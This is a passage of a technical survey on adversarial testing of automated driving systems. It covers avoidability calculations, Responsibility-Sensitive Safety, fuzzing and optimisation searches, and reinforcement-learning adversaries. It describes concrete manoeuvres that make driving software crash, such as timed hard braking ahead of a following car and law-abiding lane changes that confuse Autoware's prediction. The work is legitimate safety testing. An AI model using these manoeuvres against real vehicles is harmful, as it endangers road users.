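TTC gives the time left but not whether that time is enough. For that, the tester can calculate the deceleration needed to avoid the crash. Suppose the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate *a*. The ego vehicle loses the closing speed Δ*v* in a time of Δ*v* / *a*, and the gap shrinks by Δ*v*² / 2*a* meanwhile. The gap must be at least that long, so the required deceleration is

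*a*_req = Δ*v*² / 2*d*

The brake threat number is this divided by the strongest braking available. If it is 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. Westhofen and colleagues define a similar number for steering.

If an automated truck is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car moving at 10 m/s enters its lane, the closing speed is 15 m/s. Warner and colleagues give their truck's peak braking as 7.0 m/s².

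| Gap when the car enters | TTC | Deceleration needed if the truck brakes at once | After a delay of 0.5 s | After a delay of 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.0 s | 7.5 m/s² | 15.0 m/s² | Collision before braking starts |
| 20 m | 1.3 s | 5.6 m/s² | 9.0 m/s² | 22.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | 1.7 s | 4.5 m/s² | 6.4 m/s² | 11.3 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.0 s | 3.8 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |

At 15 metres, the truck cannot brake hard enough even if it reacts instantly. At 20 metres, it needs 5.6 m/s² if it brakes at once, which is within its limit. But in half a second the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres, and the truck then needs 9.0 m/s². The same crash is therefore avoidable with instant braking and unavoidable by braking after a delay of half a second. With a delay of τ and a braking limit of *a*_max, the truck can stop closing in time only if

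*d* ≥ Δ*v* τ + Δ*v*² / 2*a*_max

For a gap of 20 metres, the longest delay that satisfies this is about 0.26 seconds.

It seems best for the tester to fix a reference reaction delay before the test, based on what good equipment can achieve, and to report how the verdict changes with other values. Using the system's own delay would excuse a slow system, because even the 30-metre cut-in could count as unavoidable for a truck that takes a full second to react. Assuming no delay would count the time that sensors and brakes need against the software.

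An avoidable failure is one that some feasible action of the ego vehicle would have prevented. Besides braking, the truck might steer into an empty lane, or slow down earlier because the other car was drifting towards the line. Calculating that braking would have prevented a crash is therefore enough to show that the crash was avoidable, but a crash that braking could not have prevented may still have been avoidable.

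Whether a collision looks unavoidable also depends on when the required deceleration is measured. It grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so almost any collision looks unavoidable just before impact. Warner and colleagues classed four of their nine collisions as unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7.0 m/s², and the other five as planner failures. On average, the TTC fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before the collision, but the required deceleration crossed its limit only 0.23 seconds before. Some of the four may therefore have been avoidable earlier. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the calculation from the moment the hazard first became visible.

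Even an unavoidable collision can reveal a weakness. In the 15-metre case, a truck that brakes at 7.0 m/s² from the start hits the car at a closing speed of √(15² − 2 × 7 × 15) ≈ 3.9 m/s. A truck that never brakes hits it at 15 m/s, with about 15 times the energy. Both trucks violate a "no collisions" property, but a property that refers to impact speed would distinguish them.

### Why the avoidable share varies between studies

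Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used language models to generate collisions in CARLA and sorted them with an explicit rule. They sampled the ego vehicle's state over the last two seconds before impact. A collision was avoidable if, at any of those moments, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or a clear distance ahead greater than

*v*² / 2*a* + 1.5 metres

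where *v* is the vehicle's own speed and *a* is an assumed braking limit of 6.5 m/s². They say plainly that they chose these thresholds themselves rather than taking them from a standard, and they treat the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

The rule can mislead in the cut-in case. At 25 m/s, the formula gives 49.6 metres. In the 15-metre case, a truck that does not brake hits the car one second after the car enters its lane, so the two-second window begins one second before the cut-in. If the tester measures clear distance along the truck's own lane, that lane may have been empty for well over 50 metres when the window began. The rule would then class the collision as avoidable, although the truck may have had no reason to brake at that point.

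By this rule, an average of about 60% of the collisions that the method found were avoidable. The share was 39.8% in one experimental set-up and 80.3% in another with a different speed policy for the ego vehicle. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports a share above 90%, but it assumes an ideal vehicle that takes the right action about two seconds before the crash. The gap between these results does not necessarily mean that one method finds better failures, because the share of avoidable collisions depends on the assumed delay, braking limit and starting moment.

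### Following distance and blame

A driver may be able to avoid a crash that is mainly another driver's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in an attempt to calculate blame. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way if nobody gives it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

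The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Let the rear car travel at *v*_r and the front car at *v*_f. In the worst case the model allows for, the front car brakes at *b*_max, while the rear car accelerates at *a*_acc throughout its response time ρ and only then brakes, at *b*_min or harder. The safe distance is

*d*_min = max{0, *v*_r ρ + ½ *a*_acc ρ² + (*v*_r + ρ *a*_acc)² / 2*b*_min − *v*_f² / 2*b*_max}

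The first two terms together are the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward as it brakes.

For example, if ρ = 0.5 s, *a*_acc = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 7 m/s², *b*_max = 8 m/s² and both cars travel at 25 m/s, the safe distance is about 22 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the distance would be 61 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible on a busy road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values.

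With the front car at 10 m/s, as in the cut-in, the safe distance is about 55 metres. RSS calls a situation dangerous only when the distance is too short both lengthways and sideways, and the duty to respond depends on which of the two became too short last:

- If the car enters 80 metres ahead, the distance is still safe. The truck then closes to 55 metres and must brake after its response time. If it fails to do so and hits the car, it bears the blame.
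- If the car enters 20 metres ahead, the lengthways distance was already too short while the car was in its own lane. The sideways movement created the danger, so the entering car should have stopped moving across. It bears the initial blame.

But the fifth rule still applies to the truck in the second case. If the truck could have braked or steered to safety without causing another accident, it was required to, so the two drivers may both have acted wrongly. An insurer may mainly want to know who created the danger, but a penetration tester should keep the case because a truck that drove better would have prevented the crash.

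Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows the RSS rules and the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the part of the proof about motion along the road, using KeYmaera X, software that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. But regulators can't determine from a proof how hard other drivers will brake or how much caution to expect. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Some crashes are also unavoidable, since no action by a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway can guarantee that none of them will hit it.

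### Hazard arbitration

An automated adversary with a reward for every collision will soon learn to ram the ego vehicle. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, tried to prevent this by changing the reward. Their adversary controls one to three cars, which they call attackers, around the ego vehicle. The reward has two main parts:

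*R* = *R*_collision + *P*_aggressive

The first part of the attacker's reward is 10 when the ego vehicle collides with an attacker or with ordinary traffic, and 0 otherwise. The second is −10.5 whenever an attacker changes lane or exceeds a limit on acceleration, and 0 otherwise. A crash after one of these aggressive actions therefore earns 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, so the attacker does better by driving calmly and waiting for the ego vehicle to make a mistake. A small extra reward based on distance speeds up training.

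In one of the resulting scenarios, the ego vehicle was in the outer lane of a simulated motorway, with one attacker in front and another alongside. It could have slowed down, but it tried to overtake between them and crashed. Liu and colleagues tested four driving policies on a motorway, at a merge and at a roundabout. On the motorway with three attackers, the two policies trained by reinforcement learning failed in 3.7% (PPO) and 58.2% (D3QN) of runs. A policy using value iteration, a planning method, failed in 72.8%, and a more cautious version designed to cope with uncertainty failed in 85.5%.

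The researchers count these as failures for which the ego vehicle was responsible. That is probably true of many of them, but the reward only accounts for the attackers' conduct, not whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. Two cars could box in the ego vehicle without changing lane or accelerating sharply, and a crash would still earn the full reward. A careful lane change 30 metres ahead would be penalised as much as a violent one 5 metres ahead, so the reward does little to encourage cut-ins that a good planner should handle. A tester could reduce both problems by making the penalty depend on the gap and calculating afterwards whether each crash was avoidable.

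Separating fair failures from unfair ones matters when the failures are used to repair the system. Liu and colleagues warn that training on crashes with wrongly assigned blame makes a driving policy too conservative. If no action could have prevented the crash, the vehicle can only learn to stay away from such traffic, which may lead to the needless stopping that Wan and colleagues found. This is one reason to require a feasible escape before using a scenario for retraining.

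### Does a failure have to be likely?

Some failures are avoidable and clearly the ego vehicle's fault, yet arise only from an extraordinary combination of events. Researchers disagree about whether these should count. The case for ignoring them runs as follows:

1. The purpose of testing is to reduce harm on the road.
2. The harm from a weakness depends on how often its conditions arise and how bad the result is.
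3. A powerful search can nearly always find some strange combination that defeats the system.
4. Engineers have limited time, and a repair for a strange case can make ordinary driving worse.
5. The tester should therefore count failures that are likely in ordinary traffic and set the others aside.

Warner and colleagues take a similar approach, weighting each collision by the probability of the sensor errors that led to it. But their probabilities come from an assumed upper limit on sensor error rather than measurements of a real sensor, so they are not estimates of how often the collision would happen on a road.

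The reply accepts the first two premises but disputes what "how often" means:

1. An attacker chooses the conditions and does not wait for them to arise.
2. Once someone has discovered a weakness, they can use it again and tell others about it.
3. How often it causes harm then depends on how many people try and how often they succeed.
4. A weakness that is rare in ordinary traffic may therefore be common under attack.

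Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that effective disturbances "cannot be considered rare corner cases" once an adversary has found them. Wan and colleagues add that an attacker can make the consequences worse by choosing the place, such as the road outside a fire station.

The two arguments concern different terms of one sum. If a fleet drives *N* miles, the conditions arise by chance with probability *p* per mile, and attackers make *A* attempts with a success rate of *q*, then

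expected failures = *Np* + *Aq*

In the earlier example, the combination occurs once in a billion miles and the fleet drives 200 million miles, so the first term is 0.2. If, for illustration, attackers make 50 attempts and succeed in 40% of them, the second term is 20. Without attackers, the second term is zero and fixing the weakness can reasonably wait. The likelihood argument therefore applies to accidental failures but not to deliberate attacks, where the reply applies instead.

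A tester who accepts the reply still has to set priorities. Because some attacks are much harder than others, the tester can rank malicious attacks by the effort they require instead of their likelihood in ordinary traffic. Molina-Markham and colleagues estimate this effort by searching for attacks themselves, using only alterations that people would not readily notice. In one experiment, they altered the appearance and position of a simulated stop sign to try to defeat a protection that compares two image-recognition networks with the car's location and a map. They had not succeeded after 150 attempts of about an hour each. This result indicates how much work an adversary with a similar method would need, though it does not prove that no attack exists.

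Whether to judge a failure by its likelihood or by the effort needed to cause it often depends on the kind of disturbance. Likelihood is the right measure for most failures caused by random error in a truck's position estimate, because nobody at the roadside can choose that error from one moment to the next. Effort matters more for an object beside the road, since anyone can leave one there. Both measures apply to a cut-in, because careless drivers cut in every day and a hostile driver could do it deliberately. A tester should report likelihood and effort separately for such failures.

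The argument from malice also has limits, because someone willing to ram a truck can cause a crash even if its software has no weakness. In a penetration test, a fair failure should be one that the ego vehicle could have avoided, and preferably one that a careful human driver would have avoided too. By that standard, a crash after the 15-metre cut-in is not a fair failure if the truck has no room to steer, but a crash after the 25-metre cut-in exposes a weakness if the automated truck takes a full second to brake.

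## Searching for failing scenarios by optimisation and fuzzing

Once a tester has a safety property, looking for a failure becomes a numerical search. Let *x* be the list of a scenario's parameters, such as the gap at which another car cuts in and that car's speed. Let *f*(*x*) be the safety margin of the resulting run, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. If the time to collision (TTC) must stay above 1.5 seconds, for example, *f*(*x*) is the lowest TTC in the run minus 1.5. The tester wants to find any *x* for which

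*f*(*x*) < 0

Engineers call this falsification, because one such *x* disproves the claim that the system always satisfies the property. Proving the claim would mean covering every possible *x*. The margin *f* depends on the driving software, the physics and the other traffic, so nobody can write it down as a formula. The tester can only choose an *x*, run the simulation and read off the margin.

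The obvious method is to try every combination of parameter values on a grid. A gap of 5 to 50 metres in steps of 1 metre has 46 values, and a speed of 0 to 30 m/s in steps of 1 m/s has 31, which makes 46 × 31 = 1,426 runs. At a minute each, they take about a day. A third parameter with 50 values raises the total to 71,300 runs, which take about 50 days, and a fourth of the same size raises the time to almost seven years. The grid can also miss failures that lie between its points, such as one that occurs only at gaps between 19.2 and 19.8 metres.

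Random sampling does not use a fixed grid, but if failures occupy a thousandth of the space, it needs 1,000 runs on average to find one. Better methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next. Like the gradient estimates described earlier, they need a graded margin, not just a record of whether there was a crash.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations because it uses some computation to choose each run. The tester makes a few runs and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to their margins. For any untested *x*, the model gives a predicted margin μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested points and large far from them. The model is a surrogate for the margin only and does not represent how the driving software works.

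The next step is to work out which run is most worthwhile. Let *f*_best be the lowest margin so far. The expected improvement is the average amount by which a run at *x* would lower it, with a worse result counting as zero:

EI(*x*) = (*f*_best − μ) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (*f*_best − μ) / σ

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 2 seconds. One candidate has μ = 1.8 and σ = 0.1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.20. Another, in an unexplored part of the space, has μ = 4 and σ = 3, which gives 0.45. The method runs the second because its expected improvement is higher, even though its predicted margin is larger. The second candidate has about a 9% chance of a negative margin, while the first has practically none. The tester adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats until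 they find a failure or the budget runs out.

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) compared Bayesian optimisation with the cross-entropy method, which samples manoeuvres from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the most successful ones and samples again. In the CARLA simulations, an attacker drives ahead of three cars on a straight motorway. All three use adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set distance to the car in front and is driver assistance, not an ADS. The attacker tries to make two of the three cars collide without being hit itself.

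To turn this double aim into one number, the researchers use temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, "eventually" a maximum, "and" a minimum and "or" a maximum. Let *d*₀(*t*) be the gap between the attacker and the first follower, *d*ᵢ(*t*) the gaps between the followers, and *d*_safe the smallest acceptable gap. The attacker's score is then

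min { max over *i* and *t* of [*d*_safe − *d*ᵢ(*t*)], min over *t* of [*d*₀(*t*) − *d*_safe] }

This score is positive only if some gap between followers becomes too small and the attacker's own gap never does. The safety margin *f* is the negative of the score.

An earlier version of the method fixed the shape of the manoeuvre and searched over a few parameters, such as when the attacker brakes and how hard. D4+ searches over the whole throttle-and-brake function. It chooses a value from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle) every six seconds and joins the values with a smooth curve, so eight numbers describe a 42-second manoeuvre. Choosing a value 20 times a second would take 840 numbers.

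With 100 runs for each combination of settings, Bayesian optimisation produced 1,594 crashes when the cars started from rest and 1,840 when they were already at a steady speed, compared with 369 and 869 for the cross-entropy method. The two methods were much closer with the fixed shapes. Bayesian optimisation produced 246 crashes for one shape and 178 for the other, and the cross-entropy method produced 185 and 169. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest that 100 runs were too few for the cross-entropy method once there were more variables. More runs might therefore change the ranking.

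The cruise control in these tests kept only 3 to 15 metres between bumpers at 20 to 30 m/s. Under the example values given earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the safe distance at 25 m/s is about 22 metres, which is longer than any distance tested. The attacks succeeded least often at 11 metres or more. The search therefore shows mainly that the cars followed too closely, but the designer can also use it to estimate roughly how much distance this controller needs.

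### Evolutionary fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. For an ADS, the inputs are scenarios. An evolutionary fuzzer works in a loop:

1. Start with a few ordinary scenarios, called seeds.
2. Mutate one of them, for example by moving a pedestrian, changing a car's speed or adding a cyclist.
3. Run the new scenario in the simulator.
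4. Score it by its safety margin or some other measure.
5. Keep it as a seed if it scores better than the scenario it came from, and return to step 2.

Unlike Bayesian optimisation in its usual form, the loop needs no fixed list of parameters, so a mutation can add or remove a road user. But it can get stuck when every small change to the current scenario makes it safer, although a very different scenario would fail. One remedy is to restart with new seeds. Another is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse scenario. If the score is worse by Δ, the search accepts the scenario with probability

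exp(−Δ / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", starts high and falls, so that the search moves around freely at first and settles down later.

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) uses simulated annealing to test Apollo. The scenarios come from a Chinese database of crash investigations. Zhou selected 143 crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2017 to 2023 and reconstructed the speeds and positions before impact, partly from video. Rear-end crashes were the most common type. Each test sets the speed of the ego vehicle, the speed of the car in front, the distance between them and how hard the front car brakes. Running all 60,480 combinations within the chosen ranges and steps would take 42 days at a minute each.

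The search repeatedly replaces part of the current scenario and looks for a more dangerous version near the result. It learns which kinds of replacement have worked and uses them more often. Zhou reports that it found 96.8% of the crash scenarios, 92.1% of the near-crashes and 84.0% of all safety-critical scenarios. A scenario counted as safety-critical if a generalised TTC fell to 2 seconds or less. Random testing, a genetic algorithm and a simpler form of annealing all found substantially smaller shares.

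Such percentages are unusually informative, but they can be calculated only because the scenario space is small enough to count what the search missed. All the scenarios take place on a straight, dry road in daylight. They also come from crashes between human drivers, and an ADS may fail in situations that people handle easily.

### Steering the search with signals from the system

Most scenarios never come close to a collision, so the safety margin gives the search little guidance. A tester with grey-box access can use signals from inside the system instead. If Apollo fails to detect a pedestrian in half the camera frames but still passes her safely, the missed detections are a reason for the fuzzer to vary this scenario further, even though no collision occurred.

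Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a fuzzer on this idea and tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, an open-source simulator. The simulator provides the true position of every obstacle, so the fuzzer can match the true obstacles with Apollo's detections ten times a second. It mutates scenarios in six ways, such as adding an obstacle or turning one by 90 degrees. To select which scenarios to keep, the researchers used the average number of obstacles that Apollo failed to detect and the number of artificial neurons in Apollo's detection networks that became active in the new scenario but not in the old one, on the theory that unfamiliar activity may reveal untested behaviour.

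They ran 1,200 five-second rounds. In the median neuron-guided round with both camera and lidar, Apollo detected 60% of the obstacles. The paper describes this as six in ten missed, but its measure, recall, is the share detected. Vehicles were detectable in a median of 80% of frames and pedestrians in only 30%. The researchers then extended selected rounds to 45 seconds to see how the car behaved. They count 11 rounds with bad outcomes, although their breakdown of eight collisions, one needless stop and four wrong destinations adds up to 13. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. In another, it detected a pedestrian in about 45% of frames over four seconds, and reliably only in the last half second, too late to stop.

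These are plausible weaknesses, but Pham and colleagues report no unguided search for comparison, so it is unclear how much the signals helped. The neuron signal looks weak. Over 300 scenarios, the share of neurons activated in the lidar network rose only from 81% to 83%, and measuring it required slowing the simulator to a fifth of real time. The undetected-obstacle signal is more closely related to danger and also produced a wider spread of obstacle positions around the car.

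*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) starts from runs in which nothing went wrong. Its tool, Foresee, uses the vehicles' positions, speeds and turning rates to find moments when another road user crossed the ego vehicle's path or would have come dangerously close after a small change in its motion. It ranks these moments, cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around the riskiest, and replays each clip in four altered versions, for example with a different model of car or a new steering angle for the nearest vehicle. This avoids simulating a whole route to reach one interesting junction. The forecast requires no access to the driving software's code, since an outside observer could measure the same motion, at least roughly.

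They tested InterFuser and TransFuser, two research systems that combine camera and lidar data with neural networks, in CARLA. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with 10-second clips around up to four moments per run:

| How the tester chose the moments | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| By how unfamiliar the camera images were (SelfOracle) | 65 | 23 |
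| By forecast near misses (Foresee) | 94 | 28 |

The forecast clearly helped with InterFuser, but on TransFuser it was only very slightly better than random choice. Naziri and Stocco also tried clips around every second of every InterFuser run. This took about 43 days over three repetitions and produced 233 collisions on average with 10-second clips. Foresee found about 40% as many while examining only a few moments in each run.

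### Adversarial drivers that obey the law

The fuzzers described so far mostly change a scenario before it starts. A search can also control another car throughout the run and respond to what the ego vehicle does. Song, Ozmen and colleagues did this in CARLA with ACERO, a tool presented in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested Autoware and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

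The attacking car must satisfy seven constraints. It must obey signals and speed limits, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance when following or changing lanes, and avoid touching any other vehicle. It also can't brake and accelerate at once, or use more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering. These constraints rule out ramming and the hardest braking, so the attack might look merely inconsiderate to an observer.

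ACERO builds the manoeuvre one command at a time. It divides the area that the attacking car can reach next into a grid, samples a command for each cell and simulates them all. It discards commands that break a constraint and, from the rest, keeps the one that lowers the victim's safety margin most. At the next step, it samples only commands that continue the same change in the cars' relative position. Each trial has to begin from the same moment. Because the driving software also uses earlier camera frames, ACERO restarts the scene and repeats all the previous commands instead of only restoring the cars' positions.

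In 7,000 test cases, the search found 341 violations, 219 by openpilot and 122 by Autoware. About 58% ended with the victim hitting another vehicle, 8.5% with it hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 7% with it hitting a fixed object. Most of the rest were lane departures without a collision. In one Autoware case, a police vehicle was stationary in the road ahead. Autoware normally stopped for it, but when the attacking car began a lane change and then passed the police vehicle, the prediction module assigned the attacking car's predicted path to the police vehicle. Autoware therefore predicted that the police vehicle would turn out of the way, and drove into it.

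Song and colleagues also ran 700 test cases in which the attacker obeyed the constraints but chose its commands without guidance. They report 16 violations and a rate of 1.4%, although 16 of 700 is 2.3%. With guidance, the rate under the same traffic and weather was 5.1%, about two to four times as high, depending on which unguided rate is used.

However, guided tests took much longer. A guided test of openpilot lasted 251 seconds on average, while the published timings imply about 12 seconds for an unguided one. A tester could run about 20 unguided tests in the same time and would probably find more violations. Autoware takes more than five minutes to start in either case. A guided test took 542 seconds, compared with about 330 for an unguided one, so guidance was probably worthwhile. The best search method therefore depends partly on how long the system under test takes to restart.

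*ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses several adversarial cars at once, one for each lane by default. The cars follow hand-written rules instead of a learned policy. An adversarial car changes lane towards the ego vehicle when the two are alongside, and slows down when the ego vehicle is behind. It plans a smooth path and adjusts its speed to arrive where the ego vehicle will be. A genetic algorithm, which mutates scenarios and combines parts of them, chooses the starting positions and the weather.

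AdvFuzz, random traffic and three earlier search tools were each run for 12 hours against Apollo 8.0 on a two-lane urban road in the LGSVL simulator. After each collision, AdvFuzz uses a rule to decide which car caused it. The car behind is generally responsible for a rear-end crash, and a car still changing lanes is responsible if it hits one that has the right to the lane.

| Search | Scenarios | Violations | Attributed to Apollo | Types attributed to Apollo |
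|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 900 | 92 | 5 | 2 |
| NSGAII-DT | 922 | 211 | 13 | 2 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 566 | 260 | 37 | 5 |
| AutoFuzz | 917 | 163 | 28 | 6 |
| AdvFuzz | 708 | 540 | 470 | 10 |

AdvFuzz found a violation attributed to Apollo every minute and a half, while AV-Fuzzer, the next fastest, took almost 20 minutes to find each one. In one type of violation, Apollo mistook two cars that had collided for a single vehicle and hit one of them. In another, it began to overtake, hesitated between the lanes and got stuck. On a four-lane highway, AdvFuzz found 14 types of violation, but the share of violations attributed to Apollo fell from 87% to 69%.

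### Which violations should count?

Comparing tools by these totals can be misleading, because a total can include repeats of the same failure, faults in the test equipment and crashes that no driver could have avoided. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier search that generated 1,109 crashes in 240 hours. Manual diagnosis showed that other vehicles had caused all of them.

Duplicates inflate the totals most. Song and colleagues grouped their 341 violations into 28 clusters by the shape of the attacking car's path. The 470 violations in the AdvFuzz table represent ten types. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues sorted the successful manoeuvres from one of the most productive settings in D4+ into just two clusters. Researchers call it mode collapse when a search keeps returning variants of one failure. Rewarding low margins encourages this, because the easiest way to find another failure is to stay close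 to the last one.

The number of clusters does not equal the number of faults either. Song and colleagues used a different similarity threshold for each safety rule, and a stricter threshold would have produced more clusters. Different manoeuvres can also expose the same fault. In one Autoware case, the planner failed to slow down because one parameter had been left at zero, and the car avoided the crash when the researchers changed the value. Any manoeuvre that required the planner to slow down in that way could have exposed the same fault.

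The test setup can cause failures of its own. Lu and colleagues warn that parts of Apollo slow down after long periods of continuous simulation, which may produce violations that would not happen on a freshly started system. They restarted the modules periodically to reduce this. In CARLA, Naziri and Stocco found that a vehicle placed at the start of a clip could collide with an invisible object on the road, so they placed vehicles slightly above the surface and let them drop. Pham and colleagues compared the sensor data at several points between the simulator and Apollo to check that it had not changed along the way.

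Repeating the scenario helps expose such problems, but a failure that does not recur may still be real. Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each cluster with random errors of up to 5% in the attacker's commands. About a quarter of the replays succeeded against each system, openpilot and Autoware. In different weather, the attacks worked in 37% of conditions against openpilot and 23% against Autoware. Some of the failures may therefore be real but occur only under narrow conditions, which matters for an attacker who has to reproduce the manoeuvre by hand.

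Unavoidable crashes are harder to remove because the AdvFuzz rule only assigns blame. In the earlier 15-metre cut-in, the truck would be at fault under the rule as soon as the other car had completed its lane change, even if the truck could not have braked or steered clear. The AdvFuzz results suggest that close manoeuvres mattered. When Lu and colleagues doubled the length of the zones in which the adversarial cars react to the ego vehicle, from 20 to 40 metres, Apollo had more room to respond, and the violations attributed to it fell from 470 to 129. Some of the violations that disappeared may have been unavoidable, and others may have been failures to react quickly enough. Separating them would require calculating whether each crash could have been avoided.

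The same check would be useful for Foresee, which counts collisions without assigning blame. One of its mutations gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from the full range, so that vehicle could swerve into the ego vehicle. Parameters derived from crashes can also produce unfair tests. In the most demanding case in Zhou's parameter space, the ego vehicle is travelling at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 metres behind a car that is travelling at 5.5 m/s and braking at 1.85 m/s². The earlier braking formula, adjusted for the front car's braking, gives a required deceleration of about 6.3 m/s² if the ego vehicle reacts at once and about 11 m/s² if it reacts after half a second. Most cars cannot brake at 11 m/s².

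The objection invalidates the raw totals but not the searches, because the deer, the police vehicle and the zero parameter each give an engineer something to investigate. A fairer comparison would count distinct failures that recur on a freshly started system and that a reasonable reaction would have prevented. It would also give an unguided search the same computing time. None of these experiments does all of this, and even partial corrections change the results considerably. For example, AdvFuzz found 17 times as many violations attributed to Apollo as AutoFuzz did, but only ten types compared with AutoFuzz's six.

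## Training an adversary with reinforcement learning and diffusion models

Most of the searches described so far choose a scenario, run it and then try another. An adversary can instead learn a policy, a function that maps the traffic at each moment to the adversary's next move. It can then respond differently to an ego vehicle that brakes early and one that brakes late. The tester can also reuse the trained adversary in a new scene without restarting the search.

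Training relies on reinforcement learning. At each time step *t*, the adversary observes the state *s*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ. The simulator moves every road user forward, and the adversary receives a reward *r*ₜ. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because later rewards still count, the adversary can learn a move that pays off only after several seconds, such as pulling away now in order to brake later. Trying every sequence of moves would be even less practical than the grid of parameter values, since three possible actions over 100 steps give 3¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

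The adversary needs many queries but not the driving software's code. In most experiments, it also receives exact positions and speeds from the simulator.

### A lead car that learns when to brake

An early black-box experiment came from Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*. Two simulated cars drive along a straight motorway. A neural network controls the speed of the rear car and tries to stay 2 seconds behind the front car, which the adversary drives. Every 40 milliseconds, the adversary observes the rear car's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the time headway *h*, which is the gap divided by the rear car's speed. It then sets its own acceleration. Its reward at each step is

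*r* = min(1/*h*, 100)

The adversary's reward rises as the rear car gets closer, from 0.5 at the intended headway of 2 seconds to 2 at half a second. The adversary can't brake harder than 6 m/s² or accelerate faster than 2 m/s², and its speed has to stay within a motorway range. Kuutti and colleagues treat every collision as the rear car's fault because the adversary is always in front.

They tested two driving policies they had published earlier, one trained to imitate a driver and one trained by reinforcement learning. Both had already passed ten hours of simulated driving behind a lead car that performed manually defined manoeuvres, including emergency braking.

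| | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest headway in the 10-hour test | 1.74 s | 1.11 s |
| Collisions in the 10-hour test | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions in 50,000 adversarial episodes | 11,227 | 16 |

The imitation policy looked safer in the ten-hour test, but it crashed in 22% of the adversarial episodes. It kept accelerating whenever the headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to wait until the rear car was accelerating hard towards it and then brake as hard as it could. The other policy crashed only when the lead car was allowed to exceed 30 m/s, the highest lead-car speed in that policy's training.

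The manual and adversarial tests are not directly comparable, because each policy faced 50,000 adversarial episodes of up to five minutes each. Within the imitation policy's usual speed range, the first collision came after 563 episodes on average, or 47 hours of driving. A ten-hour test would probably have missed it even with the adversary driving. To measure how much the learning contributed, a tester would also need to run a lead car that behaved randomly for the same number of hours.

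Each training run converged on one kind of attack. In one, the adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the rear car was accelerating hard. In another, it slowed both cars first, pulled away and then braked as the rear car caught up. Kuutti and colleagues trained several adversaries to get different kinds of attack.

### Adjusting how hard the adversary tries

An adversary that causes a crash in every run is a poor way to compare two driving systems. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, therefore gave theirs, called ExamPPO, a dial. The dial is an angle α from 0 to π/2, and the reward is

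*r* = sin(α) *r*_adv + cos(α) *r*_eff + other terms

Here *r*_adv rewards the adversary for blocking the ego vehicle's path, braking sharply near it and forcing it to slow down, while *r*_eff rewards the adversary for making progress along its own route. Raising the angle α shifts the adversary from mostly pursuing its own progress to mostly obstructing the ego vehicle. The adversary observes α, so a single policy covers every setting. It can only slow down, cruise or speed up, so it cannot swerve into the ego vehicle.

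Guo and colleagues tested three research policies at a junction without signals or signs. Two had learned by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, one of them with a memory of earlier moments. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Level | α | Rule-based policy | PPO | PPO with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9° | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 27° | 0% | 0% | 24% |
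| 3 | 45° | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | 63° | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 81° | 98% | 96% | 98% |

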